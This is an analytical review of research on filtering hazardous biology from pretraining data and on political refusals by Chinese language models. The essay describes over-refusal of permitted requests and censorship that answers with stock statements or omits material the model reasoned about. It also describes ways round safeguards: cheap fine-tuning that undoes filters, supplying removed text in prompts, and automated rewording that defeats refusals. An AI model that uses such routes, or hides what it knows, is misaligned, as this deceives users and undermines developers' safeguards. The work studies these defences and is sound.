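Commercial developers have said much less. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. The company said in the accompanying document that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that OpenAI had also hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o, whose weights it keeps private.

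Google, Meta and Anthropic also mentioned filtering for harmful content in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues cite these statements and OpenAI's, and report that none gives precise details of what the company removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the results.

Anthropic has published an experiment in more detail. Chen and colleagues at the company filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data, then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions. They had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmless ones and a version that didn't refuse requests write harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the best at telling the two apart, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used a much smaller model that did almost as well.

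The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review the documents that the small model had flagged. The resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's accuracy on questions about weapons. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents in their tests. Any developer's claim that its classifier is accurate may likewise depend heavily on which documents the developer tested.

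With the small model alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But that advantage was only 8.7 points, and the experiment can't show how the same filter would affect a model that knew far more. At stricter thresholds, the model began to lose some ordinary chemistry and biology knowledge. The post does not establish that Anthropic uses this filter for the Claude models it sells.

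Companies have reasons to keep quiet about their filters. EleutherAI mentions competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, since describing a filter means describing the data that went through it. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," Biderman told Fortune.

The Chinese government hasn't published a complete list of the websites it blocks either, so researchers find them by trying to connect. Outsiders can test a private model in a similar way, by asking it questions, but the results are harder to interpret. A blocked connection often produces a recognisable signal, such as a reset. A model could give a wrong answer about a virus because a filter removed the relevant material, because the web had little on the subject to begin with, or because the developer added a safeguard after pretraining.

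## How much can a filtered model still learn or reveal?

A private model's wrong answer could have several causes. O'Brien and colleagues could rule out most of them by training the same model with and without filtering. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens. Only the choice of documents differed, so any large difference in what the models knew must have come from the filter.

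### What the filtered models still knew

The main test was WMDP-Bio, which has four answer choices per question. A test-taker can do fairly well on it without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. To remove such shortcuts, the team showed three other language models the four answer choices without the question, and set aside the 405 questions that all three still got right, leaving 868.

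| Model | All questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions | Fill-in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | 26.77% |

On the 868 remaining questions, where random guessing scores 25 percent, the unfiltered model beat guessing by 18.2 points, the strongly filtered model by 9.7 and the weakly filtered one by 8.9. With either filter, about half of the above-chance score remained. The 0.8-point gap between the two filtered models means little, because luck alone can move a score by a point or two with this many questions.

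On the fill-in test, however, the filtered models did no better than guessing, or hardly any better. In this test, the model sees only the question. The researchers calculate the probability the model gives each of the four answers as a continuation, adjust for length, and count the question as correct if the right answer scores highest. The model can't compare the answers, and comparing them helps a great deal in a multiple-choice exam. Someone who can rule out one wrong answer per question and guesses among the other three will score about 33 percent, close to what the filtered models got on that kind of exam. General biology, which the filters mostly left in, may well be enough to rule out one answer.

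Two further results suggest that some of the remaining multiple-choice score came from this kind of test-taking. An attack that used only 32 sample questions raised the multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but not the fill-in scores, and 32 questions can hardly have taught the model much virology. The team also trained both kinds of model on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice items, to check whether the filtered models were just less used to the format. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed.

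The fill-in test may also understate how much a model has learned, because it is harder for every model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 64.6 percent on the 868 multiple-choice questions but only 46.3 percent on the fill-in test. A filtered model with a vague idea of the right answer could therefore score no better than chance on it. The filtered models seem to have lost most of the precise facts but kept a general understanding that helps them pick out a plausible answer.

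The Llama score also shows how little the unfiltered model had learned. O'Brien and colleagues stopped improving the model once it answered half of the full WMDP-Bio test correctly, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments. A filter might leave more knowledge in a model that would otherwise have learned the subject thoroughly. Anthropic's filter left about two-thirds of the above-chance score, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning or prompting would restore the rest.

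### The documents a filter misses

Some of what survived may have come from documents the filter missed. A filter that found 99 percent of one million documents on an unwanted subject would leave 10,000 in place. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues built their filter on a collection of 24,453 papers.

Whether those 10,000 documents matter depends on how often each fact appears. If *k* documents state a fact, and the filter misses each of them independently with a probability of 1 percent, the chance that at least one survives is

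1 − 0.99^*k*

If a filter misses 1 percent of the documents it should remove, a fact stated in a single document has a 1 percent chance of surviving. With 100 documents the chance is 63 percent, and with 1,000 it is almost certain, with about ten copies left on average. A filter therefore works better on obscure facts than on well-known ones. This is probably acceptable for weapons, since the well-known facts are in textbooks anyway. Even if one copy survives, the model may not learn the fact, because models usually remember things better when the training data repeats them.

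A real filter's misses are correlated. A classifier trained on English scientific papers may miss nearly everything written in another language or in laboratory slang. The 10,000 missed documents could include most of what the corpus had on some narrow topic, and the average of 99 percent would not show this.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much such errors matter. They removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve biology. When they deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors caused most of the decline. Lowering the threshold, so that the filter removed more of both the wanted and unwanted text, made up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough to learn the wanted subjects from the remaining text.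 The most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

### Fine-tuning on the removed subject

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues did this by training on the 24,453 papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps (each one adjustment of the weights) and 305 million tokens. The test was demanding because the questions in WMDP-Bio came from the same papers.

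All the models improved, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. A model protected by circuit breaking, the unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's handling of a subject, returned to the unfiltered level after only a small amount of the same fine-tuning. By this measure, filtering was more than ten times as resistant to tampering.

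The difference is much less impressive in money. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06 percent of the tokens used to train the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single high-end graphics processor and costs about $50. They call this the price of undoing the filter, which is an overstatement because the filtered models hadn't fully caught up. But another $50 would hardly deter anyone who wanted to continue. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run several thousand.

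The researchers expect the data to be the expensive part. Making the WMDP collections and tests cost more than $200,000, partly because the work required experts. An attacker wouldn't need the test questions, so her costs could be much lower, but she would be looking for information that is actually dangerous and therefore harder to find and check. The quality of the data also affects how much a model learns. When the team fine-tuned models on 80,000 of the documents its filter had removed, using 150 million tokens, they learned less than they did from the same amount of text from the scientific papers.

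How hard it is to get past the filter depends heavily on who is trying. A group with a good collection of papers needs a weekend and less than the price of a cheap phone. Someone without one faces a long search, and if she knows which papers to collect, she may need the model's help less. O'Brien and colleagues hope only that filtering will work against people who have little data.

### Fine-tuning on something else

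Most people fine-tune a model for harmless purposes, such as writing in a company's style or answering questions about its products, but even this makes many safeguards fail. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning procedure with Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

This is what we would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from learning it. Almost any change to the weights may disturb the mechanism that hides knowledge, but training on any amount of text about football won't supply missing facts about viruses. Filtering is therefore very resistant to accidental tampering by users, and it needs no upkeep from the developer.

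The result does not hold for everything a developer might filter. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced unsafe pictures when a classifier had labelled every training image safe. Fine-tuning them on another set of entirely safe images, chosen for their beauty, raised the rate of unsafe pictures in every case, by 9.4 percentage points for one model. An unsafe picture may need no special knowledge, since a model that can draw people and objects can probably combine them in ways that none of its training images did.

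### Supplying the missing text

The easiest way to give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks is to put the missing text in its prompt. This requires no further training, but the user must already have the text. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in their collection. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one.

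The test made this route look somewhat easier than it is. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand, and they always supplied the correct abstract, so a filtered model could pass by reading carefully. Someone planning a real experiment would have to choose among hundreds of papers, combine them and notice when one is wrong, and background knowledge helps with all of that. Even in this easy setting, the filtered models scored slightly below the unfiltered one, perhaps because the unfiltered model could also draw on what it remembered.

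Supplied text matters more for models that use tools. A chatbot without search depends on its user to find the missing paper, and the user may not know that it exists or what it is called. A model with a search engine can identify what it is missing, look for it, read several papers and search again. Filling the gap then takes a few seconds instead of a fine-tuning run or an afternoon in a library. The user could run the same searches herself, but a virologist would get much more out of them than a beginner.

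A company that runs the model itself can monitor what passes through the search tool, and filtering could make this easier. Rathi and Radford argue that a model without built-in knowledge will have to reason at length about an unwanted task, which gives a monitoring classifier more text to judge. But the user of a downloadable model can switch the monitoring off.

Circuit breaking works well against supplied text because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information came from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore partly cover each other's weaknesses, but no combination the team tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

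### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents means either discarding a long article over one unwanted paragraph or keeping that paragraph. Rathi and Radford instead used a classifier to score each token, then tested two ways of handling the medical ones. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a blank placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them.

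They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the filter's strength as a "compute slowdown". This begins with the filtered model's average error in predicting medical text. The researchers then estimate how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model needs for the same medical error

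For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The token-filtered model was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. That is less than the smallest model in the series would have used, so the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extending a trend line beyond the data.

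The number is separate from the amount of training needed to undo the filter. Rathi and Radford measured that by fine-tuning each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical papers until its error matched the unfiltered model's. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a standard unlearning method, while undoing masking took 3 times as many and undoing document filtering only 1.5 times as many. On this measure, document filtering was barely better than unlearning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found it more than ten times better than circuit breaking.

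Token removal also made it easier to teach the model to refuse. After brief training, the token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model could simply learn to tell words it had trained on from words it had not.

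Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step on some of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make medical text less probable. This is not pure deletion, because the model processes some of the removed documents. It made medical knowledge about twenty times harder to relearn than document filtering did, though the largest model also lost somewhat more of its biology knowledge.

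The measurements of relearning cost are hard to compare, because the researchers had different ideas of what counts as recovery:

| Experiment | Largest model | Recovery means matching the unfiltered model's | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, document filter | 6.9 billion parameters | score on biology questions | not reached after 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | 1.03 billion | error on medical text | 0.10 million tokens |
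| Glarou and Jaggi, token removal | 1.03 billion | error on medical text | 0.23 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter and reversed steps | 1.03 billion | error on medical text | 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | 3 billion | error on viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |

A hundred thousand tokens, about 75,000 words or the length of a short novel, could undo one document filter, while 305 million tokens did not undo another. The models, corpora and filters were all different, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the gap. A model can predict medical papers better as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, and 100,000 tokens may be enough for that, but to answer an exam question it has to learn the particular fact. Matching the unfiltered model's error on text is therefore weak evidence that a filtered model has recovered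 the missing medical knowledge. The comparisons within each experiment are more reliable than the absolute numbers, but even Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model needed only about 2 million tokens to match the unfiltered model's error.

### Protein models trained without viruses

Some language models learn from biological sequences instead of words. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to predict letters that researchers have hidden. Such models can help scientists estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein. They could also help someone alter a virus, so a few developers have left viral sequences out of the training data. The training data for Evo 2, which learns from DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or other organisms with complex cells.

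Researchers have since fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes and improved some of its abilities. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests comparing the model before and after such fine-tuning. These tests can't show how much of the ability lost to filtering was recovered, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. At the largest size, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and made almost no difference for other proteins. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For some other families, the filtered model predicted the effects of mutations about as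 well as the unfiltered one.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. It made the model slightly worse at other proteins, but that probably wouldn't matter to an attacker. The data are also easier to get than weapons papers, since the researchers took their proteins from a standard public database. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering is moderately effective, but that anyone with modest resources and the relevant sequences can undo it.

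### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Filtering makes a bigger difference to larger models, at least within the range of sizes that researchers have tried. Rathi and Radford found this for medical text, and Maiwald and colleagues found it for viral proteins. This happens because larger unfiltered models learn more from the unwanted documents, so filtering prevents more learning.

But the filtered models improve with size too. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered protein models and by 0.071 for those trained without viral proteins. The filtered models therefore gained about 36 percent as much from scale, though with only 31 sets of viral measurements the true share could be anywhere from 13 to 60 percent. On other proteins, they gained 99 percent as much. A widening gap is only partly reassuring if the danger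 depends on what a model can do, and not on how far it lags behind an unfiltered one.

The evidence on how model size affects relearning is mixed. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the fine-tuning needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, as the models grew ninefold. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. The protein models, by contrast, needed a larger share as they grew.

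The language models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are much larger. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses, or from a handful of examples returned by a search tool. The 10,000 missed documents in the example above would then matter far more than they do for a small model.

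### Can a model work out what the filter removed?

Developers worry that a model could piece together removed knowledge from hints in the remaining documents. Some of these hints are fragments that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English web pages, a few of which quoted a sentence or two of French. The model still learned some basic French. A filter that classified whole pages would have labeled those pages English and kept them, which is one argument for filtering by token.

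Inference is different because the model has to derive information that is nowhere in the data. The comparison between masking and removal offers a clue. Neither model had practised predicting medical words, but undoing removal took about four times as much fine-tuning as undoing masking. Reading those words as context seems to have left the masked model better prepared to learn medicine, though the placeholders may also have harmed the other model in some unrelated way.

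The protein models give stronger evidence. They improved at predicting viral mutations without training on any viral proteins, presumably because viral proteins fold by the same chemistry as other proteins. A model that learns the general rule can apply it to the cases the filter removed. Deleting those cases won't be enough to remove the ability if the developer wants to keep the rule for other uses.

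Many facts don't follow from any rule, so a model can't work out from general biology which strain a laboratory used or what number it measured. The fill-in scores in *Deep Ignorance* fit this, since the filtered models had read plenty of biology and still could not pick out the specific answers. But those models answered without working through the problem, and a stronger model with time to reason might fill more of the gaps. None of these experiments tested this directly by removing one particular fact, leaving the clues to it in place, and then asking the model for it.

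## Do refusals by Chinese models follow the censors' pattern, and how firm are they?

A model that refuses to answer a question may well know the answer, unlike a model that never learned it because the training data was filtered. Chinese models refuse political questions much more often than American models do. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10 percent (ChatGLM) to 60 percent (BaiChuan). No American model refused more than 2.8 percent.

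Many of the questions concerned events and people that the government is known to censor. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which people in China can look up on Baidu, so general differences in ability or training don't fully explain it. But a refusal rate doesn't show which requests a company wants its model to refuse, or why. The censors that King and colleagues studied were far more likely to remove posts about events that could bring people together than posts that only criticised the government. A model could refuse 60 percent of political questions without making that distinction.

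### Matched requests

In a September 2026 preprint, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues looked for the distinction directly. They wrote 216 requests from "an ordinary citizen" and sent them to ten models: four Chinese, four American and two small downloadable ones. In half the requests, which had high collective-action potential, the citizen asked for help recruiting residents for a peaceful, lawful strike, petition, boycott or similar event. In the other half, the citizen asked for help with something they would write alone, such as a newspaper opinion piece. The citizen either supported or opposed a policy, such as a pension reform. The requests came in matched sets of three, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented town, and only the names of the cities and the government changed within each set.

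In English, the Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set abroad and 28.5 percent of those set in invented towns. For instance, when the citizen wanted to organise a petition in a Canadian city, Kimi supplied a practical plan. When the same request named Chinese cities, it gave no plan and pointed the user to official channels. Refusal rates were similar for foreign and invented places, so the models were not just reacting to place names. Two language models classified the answers as refusals or not, and people who checked a sample of 480 found almost the same gap.

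The Chinese models also refused 59.7 percent of the requests to organise, compared with 32.6 percent of the requests to express an opinion. The difference appeared on both sides of the argument:

| The citizen's position | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% refused | 53.7% refused |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

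Organising in support of the government led to more refusals than criticising it without organising. The 2013 theory predicts this order, which would be hard to explain if the refusals served only to shield the government from criticism. But opposing the government still raised refusals by 15 points, whereas in King and colleagues' experiment with planted posts it made almost no difference to what the censors removed.

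### Differences between the models

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. The last column of this table is the refusal rate for organising minus the refusal rate for expressing an opinion.

| Model | Set in China | Set abroad | Effect of organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
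| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | +14.5 points |

DeepSeek refused nearly everything political about China, whatever the citizen wanted to do, so it did not follow the censors' distinction. Doubao also refused almost every request set in China, so the large effect of organising on its refusals must have come almost entirely from requests about other places.

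Liu and colleagues had expected organising to matter most in requests about China, because a protest in Lyon doesn't threaten the Chinese government. Their totals don't support this. The four Chinese models together declined 248 of the 288 requests set in China, so organising could have raised the refusal rate there by at most 28 points. To produce the overall effect of 27 points, it must have raised the rate elsewhere by at least 26. The models may well be sensitive to organising in general, as well as to China.

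As a partial check, the researchers also asked for help organising harmless events, such as a charity book drive or a tree-planting day. Here, organising raised the Chinese models' refusals by only 8 percentage points, or about two extra refusals in 24 requests. The effect was roughly 19 points larger for political requests. That difference is statistically significant for these four models (p = 0.037), but not if they are treated as a sample of Chinese models in general (p = 0.26).

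The American models showed weaker versions of both patterns. They refused nearly a quarter of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, and they refused requests for help with organising more often than requests for help with expressing opinions. No Chinese regulator supervises the companies that developed these models, but they may be cautious because helping someone organise a protest in China could put her in danger. The same concern could explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, but it would hardly explain why they refused requests to praise a government policy in a newspaper.

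A broader comparison between the two countries was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues compared 58 harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with 58 harmful non-political requests. The Chinese models refused 88.8 percent of the political requests and the American models 64.7 percent. For the non-political requests, the rates were 100 and 94.3 percent, so the gap between the countries was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese" give a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini, the two American models that refused least, removed the difference. The comparison is also a poor test of state censorship, because a developer in any country might want its model to refuse to help rig an election.

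None of these comparisons can show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese and American companies also differ in their training data, engineers and customers, and Liu and colleagues observed only the finished models. The matched requests do show that changing the country in a request, and nothing else of substance, greatly changes what the Chinese models will do.

### Criticism without organising

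The Chinese models refused 42 percent of the requests to criticise the government without involving anyone else. Censors who followed the 2013 pattern would have left most such criticism up. However, for three of the 18 topics, even the version without organising was a request for help with a "strike brief", and the word "strike" may have caused some refusals.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models could tell the two kinds of request apart by showing them the same requests in Chinese and asking only how much each one involved organising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95 percent of the solitary requests and nearly all of the organising ones. Doubao declined to label most of the requests about organising in China, so it is unclear whether it can tell the two kinds apart.

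Kimi refused 8 percent of the requests it had labelled as not organising anyone, while Qwen refused 18 percent of those it had labelled that way and DeepSeek 35 percent. These figures combine labels given in Chinese with refusals given in English, so they are provisional. A third of the requests were set in China, and DeepSeek refused 90 percent of those, which would account for most of its 35 percent. DeepSeek could recognise organising, but its refusals seem to have depended on the country where a request was set.

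Over-refusal may also make it harder for the government to monitor its own officials. If China's leaders use complaints to find bad officials, as King and colleagues argue, a chatbot that won't help anyone write a complaint gets in the way. The effect is probably small for now, because people can still write their own complaints, and the company that runs the chatbot can read the request whether or not the model helps.

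### Does legal liability explain the over-refusal?

Liu and colleagues suggest the reason could be what legal scholars call collateral censorship. This happens when the law punishes a company for letting forbidden material through but not for blocking permitted material, so the company blocks too much.

Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *p* that a request is forbidden. Answering a forbidden request would cost it *L* in fines and trouble with officials, and refusing a permitted one would cost it *B* in annoyed customers. It should refuse if the expected cost of answering is higher than the expected cost of refusing:

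*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If *L* is 99 times as large as *B*, the company should refuse anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being forbidden. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used to remove biology documents had nearly the same threshold, although no law required it.

If this explanation is right, the model's ability to recognise organising doesn't matter much. Even when the model correctly labels a request as solitary criticism, the company is still unsure whether the regulator will object.

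Chinese companies do face serious penalties. According to Pan and Xu, rules that took effect in August 2023 require many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch, and the internet regulator can fine companies or shut them down. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. Pan and Xu tested only one Chinese model in a version from before the rules, ChatGLM, and it refused much less than the other three. This fits the liability explanation but is very weak evidence for it, because it is only one model and ChatGLM also came out of academic research.

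Liability explains some of Liu and colleagues' results less well. The four Chinese models refused 90 of the 216 requests for solitary criticism. Only 72 of the 216 were set in China, so at least 18 of the refusals were for criticism of a foreign or invented government. A Chinese regulator has little reason to fine a company over criticism of Canadian tax policy. Refusal rates also varied widely between companies under the same law, from 8 percent for Kimi to 35 percent for DeepSeek on the requests that Liu and colleagues had labelled as solitary. Liability could still be part of the reason if some companies are much more afraid of the regulator than others.

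The companies may also be doing what the rules require. The 2023 rules forbid content "harming the nation's image", along with subversion and separatism, and that wording could cover harsh criticism of the government even when no one is organising. Researchers drew the distinction between organising and criticising from how censors treated social media posts in 2011 and 2013. If regulators now expect models to avoid criticism as well, ordinary compliance would explain the 42 percent without assuming excessive caution.

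A third explanation is that it is hard to train a model to refuse on only one subject. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and a few censored answers about Taiwan. With ten censored answers, the model censored 82 percent of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5 percent. As the number of censored answers grew, the model also censored more questions on other sensitive Chinese subjects. A company that trained its model to refuse requests for help with protests could therefore unintentionally make it refuse requests for criticism too.

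This works together with the liability explanation. A company could probably narrow the refusals again by adding examples of criticism that the model should help with, but it has little reason to if over-refusal does it almost no harm and answering a prompt the censors want refused could get the service shut down.

A better test would compare Chinese models that are subject to different degrees of regulation. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe nearly 4,000 political figures and found that Chinese models aimed at the domestic market differed from those aimed at an international one. If liability drives over-refusal, the domestic models should refuse solitary criticism more often than the international ones, while both should refuse to help organise protests in China. But different training data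 could produce a similar gap, so even this test would not be decisive.

### Why rewording makes refusal a kind of friction

On a separate set of 144 requests for help with authoritarian abuses, an automated search for new wordings got past 74.5 percent of the Chinese models' English refusals. This figure is preliminary. Such refusals are friction in Roberts's sense, because the model can still provide the help but the user has to work harder to get it.

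The search could try up to 64 wordings for each request, far more than most people would try. In the cost model, a casual user who thinks an answer is worth two minutes of effort stops at the first refusal, even though the tenth attempt might have worked. She could ask a foreign model instead, but the Chinese government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so she would first need a VPN.

Liu and colleagues found that how often a model refused was essentially unrelated to how hard it was to get past by rewording the request. Claude and Gemini were the most resistant to rewording, although neither refused most often. A count of refusals therefore mostly measures how models respond to people who ask only once.

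### Answers that replace refusals

A user will only know to try again, or to try another source, if she realises that the model has withheld something. A refusal makes this obvious, but many of the other ways Chinese models avoid a subject do not.

When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, organising still raised refusals by nearly 30 points, but the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad fell from 62 points to 18. The Chinese models often deflected instead, for example by suggesting official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Such answers made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. If they count as failures to help, the gap in Chinese widens to 32 points, which is still only about half the gap in English, so deflection explains only part of the difference.

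Studies of DeepSeek's R1 model found two other substitutes for refusal. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 censored but three models from OpenAI and Meta would answer. R1 openly refused only 2.7 percent of them. It answered the rest with stock official statements, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. It did this even when people ran the downloaded model on their own computers, so the behaviour is in the weights and doesn't depend on a filter in DeepSeek's service. The same model can also defend censorship at more length. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports an answer about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province that justified suppressing the protesting parents and restricting news coverage.

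Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared R1's final answers with the reasoning it writes out first. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles. DeepSeek's service blocked or returned nothing for 12 of them. On another 72, the reasoning discussed the topic but the final answer contained none of its key words, so R1 evidently left out relevant material it had generated. Final answers also tended to drop language about government accountability and civic mobilisation.

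Specific events led to off-topic answers more often than general issues did. This resembles how human censors judged posts by the event they discussed. The resemblance is loose, because the researchers didn't compare events that could lead to protest with events that couldn't.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much R1 censors because they measured different things. Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 had censored, so their collection can't show how common censorship is. Qiu and colleagues started from censored topics regardless of how R1 responded, but they detected censorship by looking for missing key words. They probably undercounted, because a stock statement about Taiwan contains the word "Taiwan" and would have passed as uncensored.

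False answers are harder to interpret than either of these. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers in Pan and Xu's study were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The company may have trained the model to avoid the truth about him, or the model may have read almost nothing about him and made something up. Pan and Xu count both as censorship because the user doesn't learn the truth. But BaiChuan, which refused most often, was inaccurate only about 8 percent of the time, within the American models' range.

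The language of the question matters too, though studies disagree about how. Pan and Xu found that refusals were more common in Chinese than in English. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's status and found that DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi repeated Beijing's position or evaded the question more often in English. Ko infers that their developers were aiming propaganda at foreigners. The evidence is thin, since Ko asked only ten questions and, for two of the three models, the results in the two languages differed by a single answer. Ko is also a member of Taiwan's parliament and did most of the scoring himself.

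Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested seven Chinese and two foreign models that describe pictures. They ran 21,708 tests using photographs and written questions about sensitive subjects. They recorded open refusals separately from answers that advanced the Chinese government's account, such as describing detention camps in Xinjiang as vocational training centres. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an answer that advanced the government's account. The Chinese models gave 1.6 to 3.2 times as many of these answers as the foreign ones, depending on which of two language models did the judging.

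Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, open refusals fell and answers in line with the government's account became more common. A change in censorship policy is only one possible reason, because the newest model was also somewhat larger than the first and had a different design. One company's models also can't establish a trend for the industry. But if other companies are making the same change, anyone who counts only refusals will wrongly conclude that Chinese models are becoming more open.

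Companies may have a reason to train their models to give official answers instead of refusing. In a passage that Pan and Xu quote, the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, writes that the regulator's audits focus on "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. If auditors accept a fluent official answer as appropriate but mark down a refusal, a company would do better in an audit with the official answer. Customers would also be more pleased to get an answer than a refusal, and would have less reason to look for a VPN.

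## Does adding text change a model more than removing it?

Fine-tuning can fill the gaps left by removing text from a corpus, so developers might add text, which is the closest thing in training to flooding. For example, adding false information about a virus might make it harder for a model to learn the truth later.

### False biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of their collection of papers on dangerous biology, then mixed each version into the annealing data of a strongly filtered model.

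In the "weak" version, Claude kept the common knowledge in each paper but replaced advanced details, such as numbers, genes and laboratory chemicals, with plausible substitutes. It also made up some words. A non-expert would probably not notice the changes. In the "strong" version, Claude kept the subject of each paragraph and filled the rest with school-level vocabulary about cells. In one example, it turned the anthrax bacterium into a "mitochondrial virus".

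The false papers seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real material in later fine-tuning, but only on the multiple-choice test. They did not help against other attacks, and sometimes made things worse. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

False papers shouldn't teach models true facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers' vocabulary helped the models guess. A model trained on more biology text, even inaccurate text, may be better at picking which of four answers sounds right. The strongly filtered model also already scored at chance on the fill-in test, so false papers could lower that score only by making it prefer particular wrong answers.

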